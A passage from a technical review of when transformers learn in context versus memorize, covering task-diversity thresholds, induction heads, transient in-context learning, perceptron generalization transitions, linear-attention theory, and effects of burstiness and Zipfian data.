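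To tell the algorithms apart, Park and colleagues shuffled the states in a sequence, which affects only an algorithm that uses their order. They also checked whether a network's predictions for a new chain were closer to its training chains than to a freshly drawn set of chains. The results fell into four phases, depending on task diversity and training time. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, and then dropped abruptly.

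A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains to learn the best generalizing algorithm, sixteen times as many as the original network. Park and colleagues argue that the wider network must have memorized faster, since it can still implement the general algorithm. But a wider network can also store more chains, so a capacity limit would also raise the threshold. An experiment to separate the two explanations has to change the network's learning speed while keeping its size fixed.

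### A first threshold set by speed

Gibson and colleagues ran such experiments on the same kind of task. Their networks went on to memorize when there were fewer than about 94 chains, and switched abruptly to the algorithm that generalizes from transitions when there were more.

The network implements this algorithm with a circuit called an induction head. The first attention layer adds to each state a record of the state before it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. This circuit took about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold, while memorization slowed as the number grew. In most of the 64 runs with different random seeds at 94 chains, the circuit either formed early or never formed.

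Gibson and colleagues describe the race with a weighted average of two circuits' predictions, *a* and *b*:

prediction = *θ* · *a* + (1 − *θ*) · *b*

Training raises the weight *θ* if circuit *a* gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit *b* does, and lowers it otherwise. The same weights scale how fast each circuit learns, so the leading circuit speeds up and the other slows down. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have been more accurate.

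To test this, the researchers slowed the generalizing circuit by cutting the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its usual strength. They didn't change how the network computed its outputs, and they trained it for ten times as long to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. In separate checks, each change affected the speed of the intended circuit and had little effect on the other circuit.

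Slowing the generalizing circuit is a cleaner test than naming the chain, because it leaves the network's size and both algorithms unchanged. Naming the chain could make memorization more accurate as well as faster, because the network no longer has to identify the chain from the sequence. Still, we would not expect the doubling if capacity set the threshold, so the evidence at this threshold clearly favors learning speed.

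### A second threshold set by capacity

Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains generalized first and memorized later. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay between the appearance of the generalizing circuit and the point where the training loss fell below what any generalizing algorithm could achieve. With *K* chains, the delay grew roughly in proportion to

1 / (7,000 − *K*)<sup>2</sup>

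By this formula, going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains makes the delay four times as long, and at 7,000 it becomes infinite. Beyond this second threshold, the network should never memorize.

They also estimated the threshold by counting how many chains a network had memorized. A chain counted as memorized if the network predicted it better than the generalizing algorithm does. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of their training chains, and the share shrank as the number of chains grew. If the share kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero at around 5,000 chains, which is roughly consistent with the other estimate.

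The argument that memory capacity sets the threshold is based on the structure of the memorizing circuit. The circuit turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector and averages these over the sequence to get a single vector, called a task vector, that identifies the chain. The last feedforward layers, called the decoder, combine the task vector with the current state to retrieve the stored transition probabilities. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain.

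Gibson and colleagues then built a stripped-down network containing only this circuit and varied its parts. The number of chains at which memorizing stopped helping rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, until the vector reached about 100 numbers, enough to hold a full ten-by-ten transition table. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered this threshold about tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states made almost no difference. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the decoder's ability to turn task vectors into transition probabilities.

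The evidence for this second threshold is weaker than for the first. Both estimates are extrapolations, and in the full transformer the loss was still slowly falling at large numbers of chains, so memorization might have come with more training. The stripped-down networks trained for a fixed 400,000 steps, and a smaller decoder might learn more slowly as well as store less. The researchers say only that the second threshold is "likely" due to limited capacity.

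Their two thresholds could still reconcile the explanations. Near 94 chains, the network has ample capacity to memorize, and the outcome depends on which circuit forms first. Near 7,000 chains, the network always learns the general rule first, and capacity determines whether memorization can ever replace it. The regression threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is more like the second, because it marks where additional training stops moving a network towards memorization rather than where generalization first appears.

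### Why some networks generalize first and memorize later

Between the two thresholds, in-context learning is transient, meaning the network acquires it and then loses it with more training. Singh, Chan and colleagues discovered this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) by extending Chan and colleagues' earlier experiments on handwritten characters. The original runs, on bursty data that favors in-context learning, had stopped after 500,000 steps. Most of the new runs continued for up to 50 million. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined, and in-weights learning slowly took over, while the training loss kept falling.

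In one comparison, Singh and colleagues divided 256,000 images of characters into either 12,800 classes of 20 images or 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with more classes, possibly because the network saw each class less often. The number of layers had no consistent effect on how quickly in-context learning faded.

Park and colleagues observed the same sequence in Markov chains. With 128 chains, the best generalizing algorithm appeared after about 600 steps, and the error on new chains later rose again while the error on training chains did not. They attribute this later rise to the memorizing algorithm's lower loss on training chains, which lets it gradually replace the generalizing algorithm even though it develops later. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a related pattern in a simpler model. Its test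 loss rises during training as it memorizes when there are few tasks, but falls throughout when there are many.

A lower training loss cannot be the whole explanation, because in the labeling tasks a network can get every training answer right by copying from the sequence. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, makes the difference there. Once their simplified model has acquired in-context learning, the copying strength *w* changes at the rate

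d*w*/d*t* = *s* · e<sup>−*w*</sup> − *λw*

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty, and *s* measures how poorly the memorizing part does, starting at about 1 and falling towards zero. A large *w* removes most of the error, which greatly slows memorization but does not stop it. As *s* falls, the penalty pulls *w* down. If *λ* is 0.001, *w* settles at about 5.2 when *s* is 1 but about 0.6 when *s* is 0.001, and by then in-context learning has largely faded. Without a penalty on *w*, the model keeps in-context learning indefinitely.

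Singh and colleagues found almost the opposite in their larger networks, where more L2 regularization made in-context learning last longer, up to a point. The results may differ because of which weights the penalty affects. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost in-context learning only when they penalized the attention layer more heavily than the feedforward layers. A penalty on all weights can also hold back memorization, and its overall effect is hard to predict.

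### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the threshold and transience without describing circuits or a race between them. Their rational account rests on the formula that balances fit against simplicity. It gives the logarithm of the odds of memorizing over generalizing after *n* training steps:

log odds = *γn*<sup>1−*α*</sup> · Δ*L* − Δ*C*

Δ*L* is the amount by which memorizing lowers the training loss, and Δ*C* is a penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated each solution's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and taking the size of the smallest file. The constants *γ* and *α* control how quickly evidence from the data builds up, and a third constant, inside Δ*C*, controls how heavily complexity counts.

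Early in training, *n* is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and favors the general rule. As *n* grows, the better fit of memorizing gradually outweighs the penalty. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

*n*\* = (Δ*C* / (*γ*Δ*L*))<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>

Δ*C* rises with the number of tasks to store. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the formula predicts that *n*\* grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn game. The task-diversity threshold is then the number of tasks at which *n*\* exceeds the length of training. Wider feedforward layers led to more memorization, which corresponds to a lower complexity penalty in the formula.

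This account explains many of the same results as the race. One of its three test cases is a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's labeling task, where its predictions matched the networks' answers about 92% of the time. But it predicts the same blend of the two solutions for every network with the same number of tasks and training steps. The blend changes quickly near the boundary, but the formula doesn't make runs with different seeds split into two groups. The kinetic account predicts such a split, which Nguyen and Reddy found, as did Gibson and colleagues.

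The accounts also differ on what happens when one circuit learns more slowly. Slowing the generalizing circuit doesn't change the general rule's complexity or its fit to the data, so the formula predicts the same threshold if its constants stay fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues allow the constants to depend on how a network learns, so they could refit them to match the doubling of the threshold that Gibson and colleagues observed, but the formula would not have predicted it.

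The rational account implies that a network trained for long enough will memorize any finite number of tasks, as long as memorizing fits the training data better than generalizing. This can take extremely long when the two solutions make nearly the same predictions. The capacity explanation implies that above some finite number of tasks, the network will never switch to memorizing, however long it trains. These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice, because a delay that grows steeply with the number of tasks can look much like one that becomes infinite.

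### Too little data to memorize

A network may also fail to memorize because it hasn't seen enough data to learn what the tasks are. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived how much data each solution needs in the urn game. If there are *D* urns and *m* types of ball, a full description of the urns contains *D*(*m* − 1) independent numbers. A learner that makes the best possible use of *n* observed balls still has an average extra loss of about

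*D*(*m* − 1) / (2*n*)

compared with one that knows the urns exactly. Memorizing therefore requires many more than *D* · *m* balls. With 512 urns and 32 types, that product is 16,384, and with ten times as many balls the extra loss is about 0.05. By contrast, the amount of data needed to learn the general counting rule depends on the number of ball types but not on the number of urns. When there are enough urns, a network can learn the general rule from an amount of data that is still far too small for memorizing.

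Both predictions matched the behavior of small transformers trained on datasets of different sizes, with no constants fitted to that behavior. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network must switch from in-context learning to memorizing as the dataset grows, unless a limit on parameters or training prevents the switch.

Their result complicates the learning-speed explanation. In the Markov chain experiments, every training step used new sequences, so longer training also meant more data about each chain. Some of the apparent slowness in memorization may therefore come from a shortage of data. Such a shortage could also explain why the networks trained by Yan and colleagues kept recalling their rare tasks when each task's share of the data stayed constant. In Nguyen and Reddy's labeling task, however, a single training step of 128 sequences contains 12,800 labeled pairs, more than the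 number of different pairs at the threshold. Nearly all the labels appear in the training data within a few steps, so the long delay before the network memorizes them comes from the slow adjustment of its weights.

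## Which data thresholds can be derived mathematically?

Nguyen and Reddy could predict how the task-diversity threshold grows with sequence length, but only after measuring how fast their network memorizes. In some simpler systems, theorists have calculated a threshold from the setup alone. They have bounded the number of examples modular addition requires and used percolation theory to derive a threshold for combining concepts, but the most exact results are for two other systems. A single-layer network with binary weights jumps to perfect accuracy at about 1.25 training examples per weight, and a simplified transformer for in-context regression changes behavior when the number of training tasks passes the dimension of the task vectors.

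### A perceptron with binary weights

A perceptron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Suppose it has *N* weights, each either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels *m* random inputs, and a "student" of the same design is trained to reproduce all the labels. The teacher's weights always fit, so the student generalizes perfectly once the examples have ruled out the other 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 possible settings of the weights.

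A candidate that differs from the teacher in *j* weights mislabels a random input with probability

*ε* = arccos(1 − 2*j*/*N*) / π

This is the angle between the two weight vectors as a fraction of 180°. The candidate fits all *m* examples with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If *C*(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* weights out of *N*, the expected number of such candidates that still fit is

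*C*(*N*, *j*) · (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, treat learning as a competition between these two factors. Moving away from the teacher, candidates become more numerous, up to *j* = *N*/2, but they also make more errors, so the examples eliminate them faster. For 1,000 weights, the formula gives:

| Wrong weights | Candidates | Error | Expected survivors after 1,000 examples | After 1,500 examples |
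|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 50 | 10<sup>85</sup> | 14% | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| 150 | 10<sup>182</sup> | 25% | 10<sup>55</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 500 | 10<sup>299</sup> | 50% | 0.03 | 10<sup>−152</sup> |

Candidates with half their weights wrong are by far the most common, but each example eliminates about half of them. Few candidates have only one wrong weight, and even these mislabel 2% of inputs. The last to disappear have around 150 wrong weights, and their expected number falls below one at about 1,440 examples. Until then, a student that fits every example may still be wrong on a quarter of new inputs. After that, only the teacher's weights remain, and the error jumps to zero because the nearly correct candidates have already been eliminated.

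This calculation gives only an upper limit on the threshold, because the average number of survivors can be huge even when a typical training set leaves none. Similar candidates tend to survive together, so a few unusual training sets with enormous numbers of survivors can dominate the average. Lyuu and Rivin's *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* showed that in large networks the average approaches zero above 1.448 examples per weight and grows exponentially at or below that value. An earlier proof in Baum and Lyuu's *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* required 2.08 examples per weight.

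Physicists had found the jump before either proof. Györgyi described it in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. Physicists located it with the replica method, which works out a system's typical behavior by analyzing several copies at once but relies on steps that lack a general proof. The method gives a threshold of about 1.245. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many candidates fit the data below this value, and only the teacher does above it. Haussler and colleagues note that exhaustive computer searches of networks with up to 32 weights are consistent with these results.

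Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica formula is correct for this problem and put the jump at 1.249 examples per weight. A network with 1,000 weights therefore needs about 1,250 examples. No method could determine 1,000 binary weights from fewer than 1,000 examples, because each label provides at most one bit of information.

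### When the data are sufficient but learning still fails

At 1.249 examples per weight, the data determine the answer. Finding that answer can take more data, since no computer can check 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates one by one. Barbier and colleagues analyzed generalized approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate of every weight. It generalizes perfectly only above 1.493 examples per weight. They knew of no efficient algorithm that did better and suspected that none exists.

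Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found a related obstacle, a poorer solution in which training can get stuck. This metastable state coexists with the perfect solution for intermediate numbers of examples. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* gives figures for a simplified case with very noisy training. The perfect solution becomes the favored state when the number of examples per weight, divided by the noise level, reaches 1.69, but the poorer state persists up to 2.08. The threshold measured in real networks could therefore be well above the theoretical one.

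Whether the error jumps depends on the network and on the rule it has to learn. Barbier and colleagues found that the error falls smoothly when the perceptron's weights are continuous, because the student can approach the teacher gradually. But in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) found sudden drops in error for both binary and continuous weights in networks whose many hidden units vote on the answer. These drops occurred when the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights.

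Haussler and colleagues give an example in which the sharpness of the transition depends only on the correct rule. Each input is a list of *N* switches, and each candidate rule accepts an input if certain switches are on. If the correct rule accepts everything, each example rules out all candidates that require a switch that is off in that example. This eliminates about half of the remaining switches each time, so roughly log<sub>2</sub> *N* examples are enough to find the correct rule, or about 10 for 1,000 switches, and the transition is sudden. If the correct rule rejects everything, their bound on the error falls gradually instead, with the same inputs and candidates.

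### Linear attention

A full transformer is too complicated for this kind of calculation, so *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) solves the in-context regression problem for a simplified network. This network has a single attention layer, with no feedforward layers and no softmax, the step that normalizes attention weights in ordinary transformers.

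The regression problem is the one Raventós and colleagues used. It has a fixed set of *k* task vectors *w*, each of *d* numbers. The training set contains *n* sequences, each with *ℓ* example pairs and a final input whose target the network must predict.

The network computes the average of *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> over the pairs in the prompt. Because the inputs have no preferred direction, this average points roughly along *w*. A learned matrix Γ then corrects this estimate of *w*, and the network multiplies the result by the final input to get its prediction. The prediction is linear in the entries of Γ, so training reduces to ridge regression on those entries, which has an exact solution.

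Lu and colleagues found that three ratios control the error:

*α* = *ℓ*/*d*, *κ* = *k*/*d*, *τ* = *n*/*d*²

The prompt needs on the order of *d* pairs because *w* has *d* unknown entries. Training also needs on the order of *d* tasks to show how tasks vary in every direction. The number of training sequences scales with *d*² because Γ has about *d*² entries to fit, and each sequence supplies one target for fitting them. Doubling *d* therefore requires twice as many pairs and tasks but four times as many sequences. Random matrix theory gives the error in the limit where all four quantities grow to infinity while the ratios of pairs to *d*, tasks to *d* and sequences to *d*² stay fixed.

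### What changes when the number of tasks passes *d*

To detect memorization, Lu and colleagues subtracted the error on the training tasks from the error on new tasks. With long prompts and large datasets, this gap *g* becomes

*g* = (1 − *κ*) · (1 + *cρ*/(1 + *ρ*)) if *κ* < 1

*g* = 0 if *κ* > 1

Here *ρ* is the noise variance and *c* is the ratio *τ*/*α*, which stays fixed as *τ* and *α* grow. Without noise, the gap is 1 − *k*/*d*. If *d* is 100, the gap is 0.75 with 25 tasks, 0.5 with 50 and zero with more than 100.

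The formula has a geometric explanation. With *k* random tasks, where *k* is less than *d*, the task vectors span only *k* of the *d* dimensions. On average, a share 1 − *k*/*d* of a new task's squared length lies in the remaining dimensions, where the network has learned nothing. Once there are *d* tasks, their vectors span the whole space.

The gap falls in a straight line to zero and stays there, so the transition is a kink in the curve rather than a jump like the one in the perceptron's error. With shorter prompts the kink becomes a smooth bend, after which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*κ*. The memorizing estimator, which averages stored tasks, would need a number of tasks exponential in *d* to close the gap.

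Lu and colleagues then trained small transformers with ordinary softmax attention. For a network with two attention layers, the curves for 20, 40 and 80 dimensions nearly coincided when plotted against *k*/*d*, and the gap approached zero at somewhat fewer than *d* tasks. They also measured how many training sequences a network could fit before its training error rose above zero. This is also where the test error peaks in double descent. According to the theory, this number should grow as *d*<sup>2</sup>, and the measured exponent ranged from 1.66 to 2.13 across four architectures.

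### Structured tasks and nonlinear targets

In the original theory, tasks vary equally in all directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, and to test tasks that follow a different distribution from the training tasks. With long prompts and large datasets, the transition still occurs, but its position depends on the number of directions in which the training tasks vary. If the training tasks have 80 dimensions but vary in only 40 of them, the transition occurs at 40 tasks. The test distribution does not affect this position.

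It does affect the error on either side of the threshold. If a test task points partly outside those 40 directions, the error from the outside part remains no matter how many training tasks there are. With finite prompts and a poor match between the two distributions, adding training tasks can even raise the test error. Letey and colleagues also found that when training tasks are few, concentrating them on the strongest directions of the test distribution can work better than copying it exactly.

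*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* extends the theory to targets that are nonlinear functions of *w*·*x*. It compares two one-layer networks. The fixed-feature network converts each input into *D* preset nonlinear features, then applies linear attention. The feature-learning network applies attention to the original inputs, then passes the result through a learned nonlinear function.

The analysis finds thresholds in prompt length. The fixed-feature network improves in stages, because it needs on the order of *d*² examples in the prompt to recover the quadratic part of the target and *d*³ to recover the cubic part. With 20-dimensional inputs, there are 209 independent quadratic features and 1,520 cubic ones. The feature-learning network has a single transition at a prompt length on the order of *d*, provided the target has a linear component. It usually needs fewer training prompts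 too, although the fixed-feature network can do better on its training tasks when there are few tasks and plenty of data. In the equations, the number of tasks appears as a multiple of *D* for the fixed-feature network and of *d* for the feature-learning one, so the number of tasks a network needs may depend on both the inputs and how it represents them.

### Adding training time

These theories describe networks after training has finished. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* follows linear attention during training as well. It breaks the network's weights down into independent directions, each of which changes according to

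*z*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = e<sup>−Λ<sub>i</sub>*t*</sup> *z*<sub>i</sub>(0) + (1 − e<sup>−Λ<sub>i</sub>*t*</sup>) *b*<sub>i</sub>/Λ<sub>i</sub>

Here *z*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the position along direction *i* at time *t*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> depends on the training data. The number Λ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature of the loss in that direction plus the strength of weight decay. The position along each direction moves from its starting value toward its final value, and it moves faster when Λ<sub>i</sub> is larger.

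If there are half as many training examples as weights, half of the curvatures are zero, and the data contain no information about the corresponding directions. When the two numbers are equal, many curvatures are close to zero, so without weight decay parts of the solution take extremely long to learn. This change comes at about *d*² examples. However, every example in this model has its own task, so it is impossible to tell from the model whether the number of tasks or the size of the dataset is responsible.

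### Why theory predicts 8 tasks and an experiment finds 16,384

Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional tasks in their main experiment, so the theory of linear attention predicts a transition near 8 tasks. Their GPT-2-style transformer had its threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks, at least 2,000 times higher. Lu and colleagues set out to explain that experiment and say that the transition they derived reproduces its findings, but the match is only qualitative.

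The difference comes partly from what the researchers measured. The theory predicts where the gap between new and familiar tasks closes, while 2<sup>14</sup> is roughly where extra data stops moving a network toward the memorizing estimator. When Carroll and colleagues instead sorted finished networks by the estimator they resembled, the change came between 128 and 362 tasks (about 16*d* to 45*d*), which is much closer to the theoretical value but still above it.

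The networks also differ in what they can memorize. Linear attention applies the same matrix Γ to every prompt, so it cannot compare a prompt with a list of stored tasks and pick the best match. It mainly learns the overall spread of the training tasks, meaning the directions in which they vary and by how much. A set of *d* tasks is enough to cover every direction. A larger transformer can also learn individual tasks, and it stops doing so only when trained on many more than *d* tasks. This fits Turnbull and Simon's finding that memorization in transformers depends on more than the average and spread of the training tasks.

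Training also differs, because the theory assumes the network reaches the best possible weights for a fixed dataset, whereas the transformer trained on a stream of new sequences and may have stopped short of its best solution. In linear attention, therefore, a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one don't compete during training. The network generalizes because its design rules out the memorizing estimator, however long it trains.

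The two thresholds are therefore probably different phenomena. The first comes at about *d* tasks, when the training set covers all directions, and the second at some much larger number, when a network that could memorize individual tasks stops doing so. A large transformer might go through both changes. The experimental threshold grew roughly in proportion to *d*, as expected from the theory, but this pattern comes from only three rough measurements, which are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A better test would add data to a linear attention network while keeping its tasks fixed. According to the theory, the network should always move toward the best linear solution for its training tasks, with no reversal like the one Raventós and colleagues observed.

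### Which predictions hold for finite networks

An exact jump or kink exists only in an infinitely large system, and these derivations also assume random inputs with a simple distribution. Not all of the derivations are fully proven. Barbier and colleagues gave a full proof for the perceptron, but Lu and colleagues relied on some unproven steps, which they checked against simulations with 100 dimensions. The error formulas for single-index targets were derived using the replica method and an unproven assumption that certain quantities are Gaussian, but they also match simulations closely.

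In ordinary transformers, predictions of how thresholds scale have held up better than predictions of exactly where they fall. The number of tasks needed grew with *d*, and the number of sequences a network could fit grew roughly with *d*². Letey and colleagues also derived a measure of how well training tasks match test tasks. In a two-layer softmax transformer with 20-dimensional inputs, it ranked test distributions by difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.99. Predictions that depend on training repeatedly on a fixed dataset are less likely to carry over to large language models, which train mostly on new text. Lu and colleagues expect this to apply to the double-descent peak.

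## How do burstiness and rare classes affect in-context learning?

A network trained on regression problems has to use the examples in its input to do well. Language models also learn from examples in their input, even though ordinary text doesn't require them to. Chan and colleagues suspected that the statistics of natural data were responsible, and found that transformers learn in context better when items appear in bursts and when there are many rare classes. In-context learning seems to improve mostly gradually as the data gains these properties, even though it can appear suddenly during training. In later experiments on text, the change was closer to a threshold, and depended on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens recurred.

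### The handwriting experiment

The experiment used images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each character was a class. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a final image whose label the transformer had to predict. Each class normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels and ignore the eight examples.

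In a bursty sequence, the class of the final image appeared three times among the eight examples. A second class also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label wouldn't work. The other sequences consisted of images drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, only about one in 200 of these sequences contained an example of the final image's class.

Memory and copying give the same answer in a bursty sequence, so only the separate tests can show which one a network relies on. Guessing would be right half the time on the in-context test, which showed four examples of each of two new characters, and usually one time in 1,600 on the in-weights test.

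Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, with the share fixed at 90%, had the same two effects. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the characters to make 12,800 classes, which strengthened in-context learning further. Part of that last gain may have a cause other than the number of classes, because a symmetrical character looks the same when mirrored and so ends up with more than one label.

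Giving a class several labels favors in-context learning. In another experiment, a class's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one, much as "bank" tends to keep one meaning within a document. The model then needs the examples in the sequence to tell which label is right, because it saw several in training.

Variation within a class also helped in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. They compared classes made up of a single image, the same image with random noise, and all 20 drawings. More variation makes it harder to memorize a class and to match two examples of it, but it hindered memorization more than matching.

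Data with these properties did not produce in-context learning in every type of network. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, never beat chance on the in-context test, even after a broad search over training settings.

### Zipfian skew

In all of these experiments, every class was equally common, and no network maintained both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies uneven. In a Zipfian distribution, the class with rank *x* appears with probability

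*p*(*x*) ∝ 1 / *x<sup>α</sup>*

where the exponent *α* sets the skew. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common ones make up 0.08% of the data at *α* = 0, 29% at *α* = 1 and 94% at *α* = 2.

With no skew, networks learned only in context. As the skew increased, in-context learning declined and networks memorized the common classes. Near *α* = 1, they did both well. This may be because the formula makes the top ten classes common enough to memorize at that point, while still drawing 71% of the data from the others. The networks did not memorize those rarer classes at any exponent.

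Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1. The researchers note that the best exponent could differ under other training conditions, so this match may be partly a coincidence. They also measured coexistence only over the last 100,000 of 500,000 training steps, and in-context learning can fade in longer runs. When the network could choose from all labels instead of just the two in the examples, its in-context accuracy at *α* = 1 was lower, though still well above chance.

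### How a network copies from its input

A name may be rare overall but occur five times in one article. The network is slow to memorize what follows the name because the name seldom appears in training. But when its occurrences are clustered like this, a pattern called burstiness, the network can often predict what follows one occurrence by copying what followed an earlier one.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network with two attention layers and a classifier, using random vectors instead of images. The network copied labels using an induction head, the same kind of circuit that generalizes in the Markov chain experiments. Given "star 4, anchor 1, star", the first layer stores a copy of "star" alongside the 4 that follows it. In the second layer, the final "star" attends to the position with the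 matching copy and retrieves the 4, which the classifier outputs. The circuit only has to detect that two items match, so it also works for items that never appeared in training.

Reddy suggests that the balance between copying and memorizing depends on how fast each develops. The induction head develops faster when the input contains more copies of an item, and the classifier memorizes more slowly when there are more classes or more variation. Nguyen and Reddy later analyzed this race.

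Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived the size of these effects for a simplified transformer with a large vocabulary. Let *f* be the share of rare tokens, and *v* the chance that a common token's next token differs from its usual one. Once the network has memorized the usual pairs, the training signal for the induction head shrinks by the factor

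*f* + (1 − *f*)*v*

If *f* and *v* are both 10%, the factor is 0.19, so less than a fifth of the signal remains. Increasing the share of rare tokens to 50% raises the factor to 0.55. Burstiness strengthens the signal too. If the relevant pair appears *b* times in a long context instead of once, the signal is about *b* times as strong.

### Why the induction head forms suddenly

Reddy traced the suddenness to the way the circuit's steps depend on one another. In his simplest model, the final item's attention to the correct label is

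e<sup>*y*</sup> / (e<sup>*y*</sup> + 2*N*), where *y* = *m* · e<sup>*p*</sup> / (e<sup>*p*</sup> + *N*)

*N* is the number of example pairs, *p* controls how strongly a label attends to the item before it, and *m* controls how strongly the final item attends to a match. With eight pairs, the formula gives:

| *p* | *m* | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
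| 0 | 10 | 16% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.9% |

Neither attention layer reduces the loss much without the other, so at first training barely changes either. A simpler strategy gets learning started. There were 32 possible labels but only eight in each sequence, so picking a random label from the sequence raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. As the network learns this, its classifier gets better at reading labels, and better attention starts to reduce the loss. The two layers then improve together, and accuracy jumps.

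To test this, Reddy used sequences that contained every possible label exactly once, so that picking a label from the input was no better than guessing. Only two of six runs then learned to copy reliably.

### Is there a threshold in the data?

This explains a jump over training time, but it doesn't imply a jump as the training data changes. Burstiness, rare tokens and variable meanings all have smooth effects in the formulas for the training signal. If different solutions compete during training, a small change in how fast one is learned could still change which one the network ends up with, and Nguyen and Reddy did find a sharp transition near 10,000 items in their labeling task.

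The handwriting experiments are too coarse to show whether something similar happened. Results improved steadily from 100 to 1,600 to 12,800 classes, but a narrow transition could fall between those settings. The researchers also averaged over three to five runs per setting, which can make a split between successful and unsuccessful runs look like a gradual improvement.

Reddy's small network had an apparent threshold at 100% bursty sequences. At any lower share, it ended up memorizing, because copying cannot solve the non-bursty sequences and training on them keeps pushing the network to memorize. But Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformer learned in context with 90% bursty sequences, so this threshold does not apply to transformers in general. The small network could also learn both to memorize and to copy when some training sequences used new classes with random labels, since it could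 solve those sequences only by copying.

The best evidence for a threshold comes from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025). The researchers generated artificial text using the statistics of neighboring tokens in real web pages, and controlled two properties of its repetitions. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared earlier in the text, and reliability is the chance that such a token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 two-layer language models on text with different combinations of the two. In each model, they measured how strongly the best attention head matched repeated tokens.

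Induction heads formed only when the two values were high enough together. The number of repeated pairs was not what mattered. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads formed. Swapping the two values gives the same 3%, but no induction heads formed. The researchers fitted a curve to the boundary:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency<sup>−0.378</sup>

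At a frequency of 1%, the required reliability is about 89%, and at 50% it is about 20%. In the fit, raising the matching score from 10% to 90% takes a 2.3-fold increase in reliability, approximately, or an almost ninefold increase in frequency. The change is therefore fairly sharp in reliability and closer to a crossover in frequency. Each combination had only one model, and every model had a context of 64 tokens, so it is unclear whether the transition narrows at larger scales.

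Skewed token frequencies mattered less in artificial languages than in the handwriting experiments. Aoyama and colleagues compared nine artificial languages with Zipfian, Gaussian or uniform token frequencies. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, close to the boundary, induction heads formed with only one language, which combined Zipfian frequencies with word categories and dependence between neighboring words. Far from the boundary, the shape of the distribution made no difference.

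### Context length and the speed of formation

A longer context gives the network more repetitions to learn from, but also more tokens to search through. In artificial tasks, the second effect is larger, so learning takes longer. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained transformers to look up a symbol in a list of pairs and return its partner. The training time before this ability appeared grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs increased the time nearly fivefold. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that this time grows with the square of the context length in a simplified transformer.

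In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, repeating the relevant symbol within the list made the ability appear up to four times sooner. Making two symbols more common across the whole training set made it appear up to twice as fast. Both speedups held on test lists without repetition. Too much repetition backfired, because the network could then pick the most frequent partner in the list without matching anything.

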